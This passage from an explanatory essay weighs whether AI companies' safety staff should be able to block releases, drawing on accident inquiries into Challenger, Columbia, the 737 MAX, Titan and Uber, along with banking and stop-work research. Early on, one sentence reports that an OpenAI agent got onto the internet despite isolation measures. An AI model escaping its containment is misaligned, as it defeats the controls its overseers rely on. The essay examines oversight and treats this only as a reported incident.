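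Amodei's most concrete promise was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic to report incidents and track safety practices, whether or not other companies did the same. Altman said OpenAI would do so too. He also told Fortune that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until 2027, citing safety concerns. According to Reporter.gr, both companies also said they would limit the pace of their internal AI development.

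The two chief executives made these promises, and no safety board is known to have pressed for them. A slower pace is also harder to check than a withheld model, because outsiders don't know how fast the company would otherwise have gone. Toner told WBOI that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely and that all the companies are improvising. An executive who promises to slow down therefore also decides what counts as slow enough. Outside evaluators could make it harder to hide an objection that management had ignored, but that would not give them the power to stop a launch.

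A delay doesn't make a model safer by itself. Amodei wrote that unusual care was worthwhile "so long as we use the time we gain well". After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and used the time to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. An agent still got onto the internet in September, though this time OpenAI noticed within minutes.

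## What happened when engineers were overruled in spaceflight, aviation and other hazardous work?

Outsiders rarely learn how an AI company handled a safety objection, but accident investigators can question the people involved and read their documents. Their reports on two space shuttles, an airliner, a submersible and a self-driving car show who could have stopped the work and why they didn't. Because governments order these reports after disasters, they include many overruled engineers who were right and hardly any who were wrong.

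### Challenger, hour by hour

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. According to testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, had argued the evening before the launch that the rings would be too cold to work.

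Before each shuttle launch, contractors certified their own parts, and then NASA's project managers, the shuttle programme manager and an associate administrator at headquarters signed off in turn. A problem that a project manager considered solved might never be reported higher up. In July 1985, after a flight came back with a damaged seal, NASA placed a restriction on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it six times in a row. Neither the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, nor the associate administrator, Jesse Moore, knew about the restriction or the waivers.

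On the afternoon of January 27, forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C). Thiokol's engineers in Utah met and were alarmed. In a first telephone conference at 5:45 pm, the company's staff suggested waiting. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, understood this as a recommendation to delay and proposed warning Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the staff had only raised questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

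The second conference began at 8:45 pm. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The coldest earlier launch, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), had left jet-black grease along a 110-degree arc of one joint. Someone objected that a launch at 75°F had also leaked soot. Boisjoly replied that the cold launch had leaked much more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

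Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, the vice president who signed Thiokol's launch papers, for his view. Kilminster said he couldn't recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy argued that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights. He said such a limit might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

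Kilminster asked for five minutes off the call, and Thiokol took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said that management would have to decide. An engineer named Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed his photographs again. Both gave up when they saw they weren't getting through. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth vice president, Calvin Wiggins, decided among themselves in favour of launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching and that nobody had polled the engineers.

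At about 11 pm Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Thiokol was still concerned about the cold but called the data inconclusive. It reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that a second ring would seal the joint if the first failed. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had already lost the argument inside his company and believed managers were entitled to decide after hearing him.

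Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended. NASA's managers told him the decision wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity. Reinartz and Mulloy then telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships but didn't mention the O-rings.

Thiokol could have stopped the launch by standing by its first recommendation, which was not to launch below 53°F, because Hardy had said he would not go ahead without the company's agreement. That gave Thiokol something close to a veto, but its managers decided whether to use it, and NASA was a major customer. The commission concluded that they had reversed the recommendation at Marshall's urging to accommodate that customer. Aldrich and Moore could also have stopped the launch, but nobody told them about the recommendation. The launch director testified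 that he and his colleagues wouldn't have launched had they known of it.

The managers remembered less pressure than the engineers did. Mason said the remarks by Hardy and Mulloy had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, partly blamed NASA's drive to reach 24 flights a year.

### Who had to prove what

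A contractor normally had to show before a launch that its equipment was ready, but that evening the engineers had to show that it would fail. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the Rogers Commission, adding that he hadn't noticed the change until days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible. Five of the joints held even on the flight that killed the crew, so a prediction that they would all fail would have been wrong.

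This reversal can decide whether the shuttle flies. Suppose the evidence suggests a one-in-ten chance of disaster. If the contractor has to prove that the launch is safe, that risk is far too high and the shuttle stays on the ground. But if the engineers have to prove that the launch is unsafe, a one-in-ten chance is nowhere near proof, and the shuttle flies. Who has the burden of proof matters most when people have little data, as they usually do when they are about to go beyond past experience.

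The next morning, there was a similar dispute over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure the agency that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a reservation, not a refusal. John Peller, a Rockwell vice president, later explained that he had never said "no-go", but had said the company couldn't prove the launch was safe, as NASA normally asked it to do. The commission found that the ice had not caused the accident and that Rockwell's position had been too ambiguous to count as a recommendation against launching. But it also criticised NASA for apparently wanting proof that the launch was unsafe. If the rule had been not to launch without an assurance of safety, Rockwell's statement would have been clear enough.

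### Columbia and the silent safety staff

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. Columbia broke up on its return two weeks after the launch, killing its crew of seven. Investigators counted three requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to a passage of their report reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

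Shuttle managers had already decided that foam strikes were a maintenance problem, and they turned down the engineers' request for pictures of Columbia. The engineers then had to show that the crew was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded, "NASA inverted this burden of proof." The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model designed for debris 400 times smaller, and their worried emails never reached the managers' team. The board imagined a manager saying instead, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." Nobody knows whether NASA could have saved the crew, because managers had assumed without any study that nothing could be done.

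NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the safety staff at the key meetings were largely silent. The shuttle programme they were supposed to oversee funded them and decided how much safety oversight it needed. The Rogers Commission had tried to fix this in 1986 by asking for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office without that authority, and the programmes and centres that safety staff oversaw still funded safety work across the agency.

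In 2002 a task force had suggested that each launch require approval from an independent safety body as well as from NASA and its main contractor, with each holding one of three "keys". The board thought this idea imperfect and recommended an independent technical authority with a broader role. The authority would set technical standards, verify launch readiness, decide what counted as an anomaly, and be the only body that could grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

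These powers would have addressed much of what went wrong before Challenger. Mulloy couldn't have waived the restriction on his own boosters. He and his colleagues also couldn't have classified O-ring erosion as normal, a classification that Aldrich said had kept the erosion out of the reports he received. By 2003 the shuttle programme had more than 3,200 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and over a third of them had gone ten years without review. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick.

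NASA responded by building a system called Technical Authority. Employees who strongly disagree with a technical decision can use it to take the matter to leaders outside their own chain of command, according to WTTW News' *In Scathing Letter, NASA Workers Rebuke ‘Rapid and Wasteful Changes’ at Agency* (2025). The system has separate lines for engineering, safety and crew health, and its officials decide whether to waive the requirements they are responsible for. It would have helped Thiokol's engineers only if NASA had extended it to contractors.

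The safeguard has not been secure. In 2025, NASA employees formally dissented in a public letter, *The NASA Voyager Declaration* (Stand Up for Science), from any changes to the Technical Authority made for reasons other than safety. An employee who explained the system to reporters asked for anonymity for fear of retribution, although the system exists to let people object openly. In February 2026, NASA's outside safety advisers also called for a strong and independent technical authority (Military Aerospace, *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, 2026).

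### The advisers who resigned

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to advise NASA after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. In 2002 the panel warned that the shuttle would face safety problems unless its budget grew. NASA then removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants, according to *Experts fired after questioning safety* (Broad and Hulse, 2003), published two days after Columbia was lost. A sixth member, a retired admiral, quit in protest. Some of those removed accused NASA of trying to suppress their criticism. NASA said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in younger members.

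That September, all nine members of the panel and its two consultants resigned. The Columbia investigators and Congress had criticised the panel for its lack of influence, FlightGlobal reported. One member called leaving the "honorable thing" because it let NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, rebuild the panel as he chose. Others were frustrated that NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough, according to *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003).

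The resignations led to some reform. By November NASA had appointed nine new members under a new charter, which provided for four full meetings a year and would expire after two years unless the administrator renewed it. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2024* (2025) notes that a 2005 law then required the panel to report annually to Congress as well as to NASA. The panel's authority is still only advisory.

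The panel had also made mistakes. In 1996 it reviewed a contract that moved much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company, and found that the change had created no unacceptable risks. The Columbia investigators later concluded that the contract had weakened the safety system.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees called authorized representatives, who acted for the FAA but were paid by Boeing. They could refuse to confirm that a design met the rules.

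The House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, included an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They may not have given in to the pressure, but a representative who is afraid to report it will probably also find it hard to withhold a signature when that would delay a multibillion-dollar aircraft.

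The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the representatives knew about the test but did not tell the FAA, which had the power to refuse certification but lacked this information. In a separate dispute, over whether debris from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, FAA managers sided with Boeing against several of their own specialists.

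Boeing also kept its 737 production line running in the summer of 2018 after Ed Pierson, a senior manager on the line, urged the head of the programme to halt it because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Investigators traced the later 737 MAX crashes mainly to the aircraft's design and the pilots' response, not to the faults Pierson described, so a halt might not have prevented them.

In 2020 Congress prohibited Boeing's managers from interfering with the representatives and ordered an expert review. The reviewers reported in February 2024, a few weeks after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. They found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had changed how it supervised the representatives, which reduced but did not remove opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still affect a representative's salary or furlough ranking.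 Europe's Qualified Persons, who are also on the manufacturer's payroll, may face some of the same pressure.

### Titan and the dismissed director

OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, gave the company a written inspection report listing safety problems. He wanted tests that could detect hidden flaws in the carbon-fibre hull. OceanGate dismissed him within days. He complained to the federal agency that protects whistleblowers, and OceanGate sued him. They settled later that year, and he dropped his complaint.

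OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including its pilot, chief executive Stockton Rush. The US Coast Guard's board of investigation concluded in August 2025 that the disaster had been preventable. It found that OceanGate had used firings and threats of firing to deter staff from raising concerns, and had failed to investigate signs of hull damage after an expedition in 2022.

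No one inside OceanGate could overrule Rush, who ran the company and championed the design. People outside had a better chance of stopping the dives, but the company had chosen not to have Titan certified by an independent organisation, and the rules that might have required certification had gaps. Lochridge's complaint went to an agency that could have protected his job but had no mandate to judge the strength of a hull. The Coast Guard investigators regarded the slow handling of the complaint as a missed opportunity for the government to intervene.

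### An email five days before the crash

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, a manager in the company's self-driving truck programme, had emailed executives and lawyers to warn that the cars were routinely in accidents and that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. He recommended cutting the number of cars on the road by 85% and putting two people in each. The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December.

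Miller could only advise. He proposed putting two people in each car, as Uber had done until the previous autumn. The lone operator in Tempe had been looking at a phone, and a second person might well have seen Herzberg in time. Five days was not long to retrain and reassign staff, but parking the cars until the staff were ready would have been quicker.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause in its 2019 report. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Miller therefore had no safety officer to complain to, and the executives who received his complaint were responsible for the testing he wanted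 to cut back. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash and later resumed them with two people in each car.

### Starliner comes home empty

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024, on a test flight meant to last eight to 14 days. Several thrusters failed on the approach, and the spacecraft temporarily could not fully control its movement. Ground tests suggested that a Teflon part was overheating, swelling and blocking the propellant. Engineers still couldn't tell how much use the thrusters could take on the way home before failing, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024).

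Boeing declared its confidence in the spacecraft on August 2. Meanwhile, NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, was trying to counter what he called "organizational silence". He recalled that when people were asked whether they had all the data they needed for a good decision, most thought they needed more work. On August 24 NASA's leaders unanimously decided to bring the capsule back empty, this time treating uncertainty as a reason not to fly a crew, despite Boeing's confidence.

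Starliner landed safely in September, although one of its thrusters failed and a backup had to take over. The landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, any more than 24 successful shuttle flights had shown that the O-rings were safe. The astronauts came home in March 2025 aboard a SpaceX capsule.

In February 2026 NASA released the report of its own inquiry into the Starliner crewed flight and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The agency's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced its engineering decisions, especially during and just after the flight. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and created a culture of mistrust (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026). Boeing replied that it had made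 substantial progress on the technical faults and changed its culture.

The safety advisory panel at first commended NASA's handling of the mission, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*, but it later became more critical. NASA hadn't declared a mishap during the flight, which would have put its safety office in charge of the investigation. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that it was therefore unclear for a long time who owned the risk and who would decide, and that many employees believed their only task was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner. Panel member Charlie Precourt thought NASA should have ruled out Starliner for the crew's return until it knew that the failures wouldn't recur. Here too, the burden of proof was at first wrongly on those who doubted the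 vehicle's safety, and NASA took 11 weeks to reverse it.

### Why the doubts about Starliner prevailed

Time helped a great deal. Starliner was docked at a space station, so engineers could test thrusters for weeks, whereas Thiokol's engineers had one evening. But time wasn't enough by itself, since Columbia's engineers had two weeks and Lochridge gave his warning five years before Titan's last dive.

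NASA was also able to say no because SpaceX could bring the astronauts home. Wilmore and Williams had to stay in orbit much longer, and two other astronauts lost their seats on the SpaceX flight. NASA's managers also had an easy alternative in 1986, when Thiokol first suggested waiting until the next afternoon. But they saw the 53°F limit as a threat to months of launches, so they saw the delay as a much bigger problem than it needed to be.

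More importantly, the doubts about Starliner reached people who could act on them and did not work for the manufacturer. At Thiokol, the engineers' objection had to go through managers who wanted to please a customer, and Reinartz and Mulloy kept it from Aldrich. At OceanGate, the final decision rested with the man whose design the objection criticised. Uber's executives received Miller's warning directly, but they were responsible for the tests.

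A formal right to refuse was not enough. Thiokol's managers could have kept Challenger on the ground, and Boeing's representatives could have withheld their findings, but both depended on someone who wanted the work to go ahead. NASA's leaders were also under pressure to keep the Starliner program going, but they had the final say over their own astronauts, and by August they were asking whether anyone could show that the capsule was safe.

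## Does the power to block a release make products safer?

A veto probably makes products safer when the people who hold it are well informed and willing to use it, but no study seems to have tested this directly. Researchers would have to compare otherwise similar companies, some whose safety staff can block a release and some whose staff can't, and companies seldom disclose whether their staff have this power. The closest evidence comes from banks, from workers who are allowed to stop a dangerous job, and from software engineers who objected to what they were building.

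### What a veto changes for safety staff

The best argument for a veto is that it offsets the pressure to launch on time. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on the fairness, privacy or safety of AI products. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff often had to fit their tests into timelines and budgets that product teams had set, and some managed only a surface-level check for bias. Leaders frequently pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and people who feel short of resources have a reason to say so, but the complaint recurs throughout the period reviewed, from 2019 to 2025.

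If a launch needs the safety staff's approval, an unfinished review delays the launch, so the product team has its own reason to hand over the model early and pay for proper tests.

When the evidence is inconclusive, a veto also shifts the burden of proof to the executive, who has to show the veto holder that the product is safe. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, compare this to a rocket launch, in which controllers ask every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. "Nobody has to win the argument," they write. The system still depends on each station knowing about the problems, and it failed in this way before Challenger's launch.

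The third benefit is that staff with a veto can object at less personal risk. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them about ethical concerns at work. One engineer worked on a system that decided whether properties qualified for insurance. He realised that rounding their map coordinates would wrongly deny some people cover, and suggested that the system flag borderline cases for further checks. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him. He quit, and called raising the concern one of the most terrifying moments of his life.

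Another engineer refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software that he thought would endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered the update. Many of his peers could not have risked their jobs this way. Some had families to support, and immigrants on work visas might have had to leave the country if they lost their jobs. If blocking unsafe updates had been part of the engineer's job, he could have done it without an ultimatum.

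Widder and colleagues recruited volunteers who had ethical concerns, so their results can't show how common such experiences are. A 2024 survey of 421 developers gives a rough idea. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye when put in a compromising position, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

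A safety veto would not resolve all of these concerns. Some of the engineers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed objected to their company's whole business, such as payday lending or weapons. A veto also does not protect its holder from dismissal. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. A company can also offer the protection without the veto. OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) not to tolerate retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith, and lets them do so anonymously. This makes objecting safer, but management can still ignore the objection.

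There is less evidence about staff at the leading AI companies. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has published 22 cases from seven AI and technology companies. Most of the six insiders it names first raised their concerns inside the company, and most went to regulators or legislators after that failed. One of them, Shane Jones of Microsoft, warned in 2024 that the company's image generator could produce violent and harmful pictures. Microsoft changed the product after he went public, and Jones still worked there when AIWI last updated his case. AIWI chose which cases to publish and did not check them with the companies, so the cases can't show how often internal objections fail. It has also been surveying staff at six AI companies about what stops them from speaking up, but does not appear to have published the results.

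### How a veto could backfire

The most obvious drawback of a veto is that it delays useful products. Suppose a company has a model that helps doctors spot a rare disease, and a reviewer holds it back for two months because of a doubtful test result. If the doubt was unfounded, some patients will have gone undiagnosed needlessly. The reviewer is unlikely to be blamed for those missed diagnoses, but would be blamed for approving a model that caused a disaster. Reviewers who want to protect themselves will therefore tend to refuse too often.

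Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of this danger, comparing the result of badly designed accountability to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing to treat the sick. They propose judging the decision rather than its outcome. If the record shows that the people responsible disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing, a review should defend them even if the product later causes harm. This would help, though probably not much after a serious accident, when the public wants someone to blame.

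A veto could also make reviewers too lenient. An adviser can say "I have a bad feeling about this" and let the executive weigh it. A reviewer whose objection would stop a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars may want far more evidence before raising it, and may describe a serious problem as minor to avoid a confrontation. One remedy is to give reviewers smaller powers alongside the veto, such as requiring another test or a narrower release. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have companies publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, because they think this is a better measure of control than the number of stops.

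Management also has more reason to pick agreeable reviewers when those reviewers can stop a launch. Axon's board could only advise, yet the council the company later had lacked most of the board members who had opposed its Taser drone. The usual protection is to limit management's choice of who holds the veto. European law, for example, requires drug companies to give it to a suitably qualified person.

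Finally, executives and product teams may take less care if they think somebody else is responsible for safety. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) found something like this among product managers who used generative AI. When several teams shared accountability without clear definitions and policies, often nobody acted. The managers tended to assume that others were handling responsible use, especially if their leaders didn't stress that everyone shared the duty. With a safety veto in place, a product manager could easily assume that the reviewers would have stopped a dangerous model.

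But advice can spread responsibility just as much, since an executive who consulted the safety staff can later cite the consultation as a defense. The better solution is to make the executive answerable too, as Anthropic does by requiring approval from both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for every important decision, and would record the name of anyone who overrides a warning.

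### Banks before the financial crisis

The best statistical evidence comes from banking, where risk managers try to restrain traders much as safety staff try to restrain product teams. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 American bank holding companies that together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

The researchers scored each company every year from 1994 to 2009 on the strength and independence of its risk management. Four parts of the score concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the directors' risk committee: whether any independent member had experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average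 committee. By 2008 every company had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished the careful companies.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price over its worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the risk management index in 2005 and 2006 had 10.64% lower tail risk during the crisis in 2007 and 2008. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between a company in the middle and one ahead of five-sixths of its peers. The higher-scoring companies also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better returns for shareholders.

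The effect was modest. From 1995 to 2010, the average fall on the worst days was 4.7%. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index went with a fall of about 4.4% on those days by one method and 4.1% by another, which compared each company with itself in other years.

It is hard to tell whether strong risk managers caused the lower risk, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire powerful risk managers. The researchers found some support for this explanation. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's culture changes slowly.

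To separate the two explanations, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's later score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. Using only the predicted part of the score, they still found that stronger risk management went with lower risk. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk couldn't entirely explain the result. The method assumes that similar banks' earlier choices were connected with a bank's later risk only through its own score, which is plausible but hard to prove.

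The index does not measure whether risk managers could block a trade. A well-paid chief risk officer probably had more influence than a badly paid one, but may still only have given advice. When the researchers examined the parts of the index separately, the lower tail risk during the crisis seemed to come mainly from the directors' committee, not from the chief risk officer's relative pay. If the same is true of AI companies, they might benefit more from directors who understand the technology and meet often than from giving the head of safety a more senior title. Tail risk also measures losses to shareholders, who already have reasons to want careful managers, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI model could fall on people with no stake in the company.

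### Why workers don't use the right to stop

Many hazardous industries have "stop-work authority", a policy that lets any worker halt a job that seems unsafe. Formally, this is a stronger right than almost any AI safety engineer has, but workers often don't use it. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, some hold back because they are new to the job or the crew, some because they feel intimidated, and some because colleagues say they have always done the job this way.

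*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. The study found that whether workers stop a job depends on the circumstances around it as well as on their own willingness. Workers worried about how others would react, whether people would believe them and whether their jobs were secure. A formal policy helped because it gave them something to point to when they wanted to stop.

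*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) draws on three months a researcher spent inside a water company, going out with six of its pipe repair crews. The crews often stopped work, usually by passing the job to another crew. For instance, a plumber working alone might leave a deep pipe to a crew with an excavator. The workers found this easy because they saw it as the best way to get the job done rather than as a safety decision.

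Written procedures seldom made the crews stop. If one crew couldn't follow a rule at a site, the next crew probably couldn't either, so handing over the job would achieve nothing. Havinga and colleagues concluded that companies should give crews another way to complete a job, one they can arrange themselves. They were also sceptical of assertiveness training. Aviation courses have made crew members more willing to challenge their superiors during training, but researchers haven't found that the wider programmes improve safety.

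This evidence comes from only one water company, and its crews were often protecting themselves, whereas AI safety staff mostly protect strangers. But AI reviewers would probably also find it much easier to say no if the company had an alternative, such as an older model it always keeps available or a limited release it has ready.

Havinga and colleagues also note that a stop-work policy often creates a duty to stop, which lets employers hold workers accountable after an accident. A safety engineer with a veto would be in the same position. If the engineer approved a model after three days of testing and it then did serious damage, the executives who had allowed only three days could blame the engineer. Anyone who accepts a veto should therefore insist on enough time and information to use it.

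### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a company plans 100 releases, of which ten would be harmful. Its reviewers object to eight of the harmful releases and 13 of the 90 harmless ones, and the company fixes any harmful product that it holds back.

If every objection is binding, the company stops eight harmful releases and delays 13 harmless ones. If the reviewers only advise, and management follows 60% of their objections to both harmful and harmless releases, it stops 4.8 harmful releases and delays 7.8 harmless ones on average. The veto therefore stops 3.2 more harmful releases but delays 5.2 more harmless ones, or about 1.6 extra delays for each additional harmful release stopped. That is worthwhile if the harm is a major cyberattack, but perhaps not if it is a minor problem such as a badly designed menu.

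A veto's advantage over advice depends on how often management already follows the advice. The FDA followed its drug advisers' votes 88% of the time between 2010 and 2021. If management followed safety advice at that rate, advice alone would stop about seven of the eight harmful releases, and a veto would add little.

The effect also depends on which objections management rejects. Executives may know things that the reviewers don't. If they heeded 60% of the objections overall but chose perfectly, they would stop all eight harmful releases and delay only 4.6 harmless ones, a better result than the veto gives. But executives may overrule reviewers when a launch is especially valuable, and the most valuable models may also be the most dangerous. If they still heeded 60% overall but only three of the eight objections to harmful releases, they would do worse than by picking objections at random.

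| Invented case | Harmful releases stopped, out of 10 | Harmless releases delayed, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Every objection binds | 8 | 13 |
| Management heeds 60% of objections of each kind | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| Management heeds 60% overall and chooses perfectly | 8 | 4.6 |
| Management heeds 60% overall but overrules most of the sound objections | 3 | 9.6 |
| Every objection binds, but reviewers withhold a quarter of them | 6 | 9.75 |
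| Every objection binds, but reviewers withhold half of them | 4 | 6.5 |
| Every objection binds, and reviewers withhold mainly the mistaken ones | 7 | 5 |

So far, the example assumes that reviewers object equally often whether or not they have a veto. If the consequences of blocking a release make them withhold a quarter of their objections, the veto stops six harmful releases, still more than the 4.8 that advice stops. If they withhold half, it stops only four. A veto and advice stop the same number when reviewers withhold 40%, because 60% of the original objections then take effect either way. In general, a veto stops more harmful releases than advice only if the share of objections that reviewers still raise exceeds the share that management would have heeded.

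Reviewers might also use a veto more carefully than they give advice. If they dropped only one of their eight sound objections and eight of the 13 mistaken ones, they would stop seven harmful releases and delay five harmless ones. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to a real AI company. A company could get some evidence by counting its reviewers' objections before and after giving them a veto and checking which products later caused trouble.

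Even with the good reviewers in this example, 13 of the 21 blocked releases would have been harmless. Executives will remember these delays, but they won't see the accidents that the other eight blocks prevented. A company may therefore be tempted to abolish a veto that works well.

### When rivals don't stop

The example leaves out competitors. If a rival releases an equally harmful product in half the cases where the company holds back, the veto prevents the equivalent of four harmful releases overall, not eight. The company still delays all 13 harmless products and may lose some customers to the rival. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that an AI company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place among the leaders without making the world any safer.

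This is a serious objection to a company stopping alone for a long time, but it is weaker against an ordinary veto. Many safety objections lead to a repair that takes days or weeks, and a company that avoids a scandal may gain customers. In the bank study, the institutions with stronger risk management were also more profitable, especially during the crisis. Caution may explain both the stronger risk management and the higher profits, but there was no sign that strong risk managers had badly damaged their banks. Reviewers can also take rivals into account, as the competitor clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks allow.

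A veto over releases may also do little about models that a company never plans to release. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view of what AI companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected the companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected a public release. Keeping such a model private could speed up the company's own research. A strict veto that covered only public releases would give executives another reason to keep the model private, and the safety staff would then have no power over the company's most capable model.

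## Which questions reveal whether safety engineers can block a release?

Companies can describe advisory and binding reviews in nearly the same words. Suppose two invented AI companies, Northgate and Calder, publish these policies.

> Northgate puts safety first. Our independent Safety Committee must review every new model before release. The committee studies the test results and reports to the chief executive, who gives its findings the most weight when deciding whether to release the model.

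> Calder puts safety first. Every new model must pass review by our independent Safety Committee before release. The committee studies the test results and reports to the chief executive, who gives its findings the greatest weight and releases the model only with the committee's written consent.

Twelve questions help to show whether a company's safety engineers can block a release. Anyone can ask them, but some people can check the answers better than others. A regulator may be able to demand the launch file, and a director can ask to see it. An investor has the most leverage before signing. Employees can compare the answers with what happened on their own last project, while a journalist may have only the published policy and whoever is willing to talk.

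### 1. Does a release need approval, or does silence count as a yes?

Suppose each committee finds that a model would help people make a dangerous virus. Northgate's policy requires only a review, so its chief executive can consider the finding and launch anyway without breaking the policy. Calder can't release the model because its policy requires a pass. If the committees are still arguing on launch day, Calder has to wait, while Northgate's chief executive can declare the review complete.

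It helps to ask what happens if the reviewers don't reply. "Then we don't launch" shows that the reviewers have real power, while "They can always object" means that the launch goes ahead unless somebody objects in time, and perhaps even then. Signed approvals for the last few releases, each dated before the launch, would support the first answer. A publishing system that keeps a model offline until a reviewer signs off would be better evidence, because nobody can forget that step.

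### 2. Who can override a refusal, and must they do it in writing?

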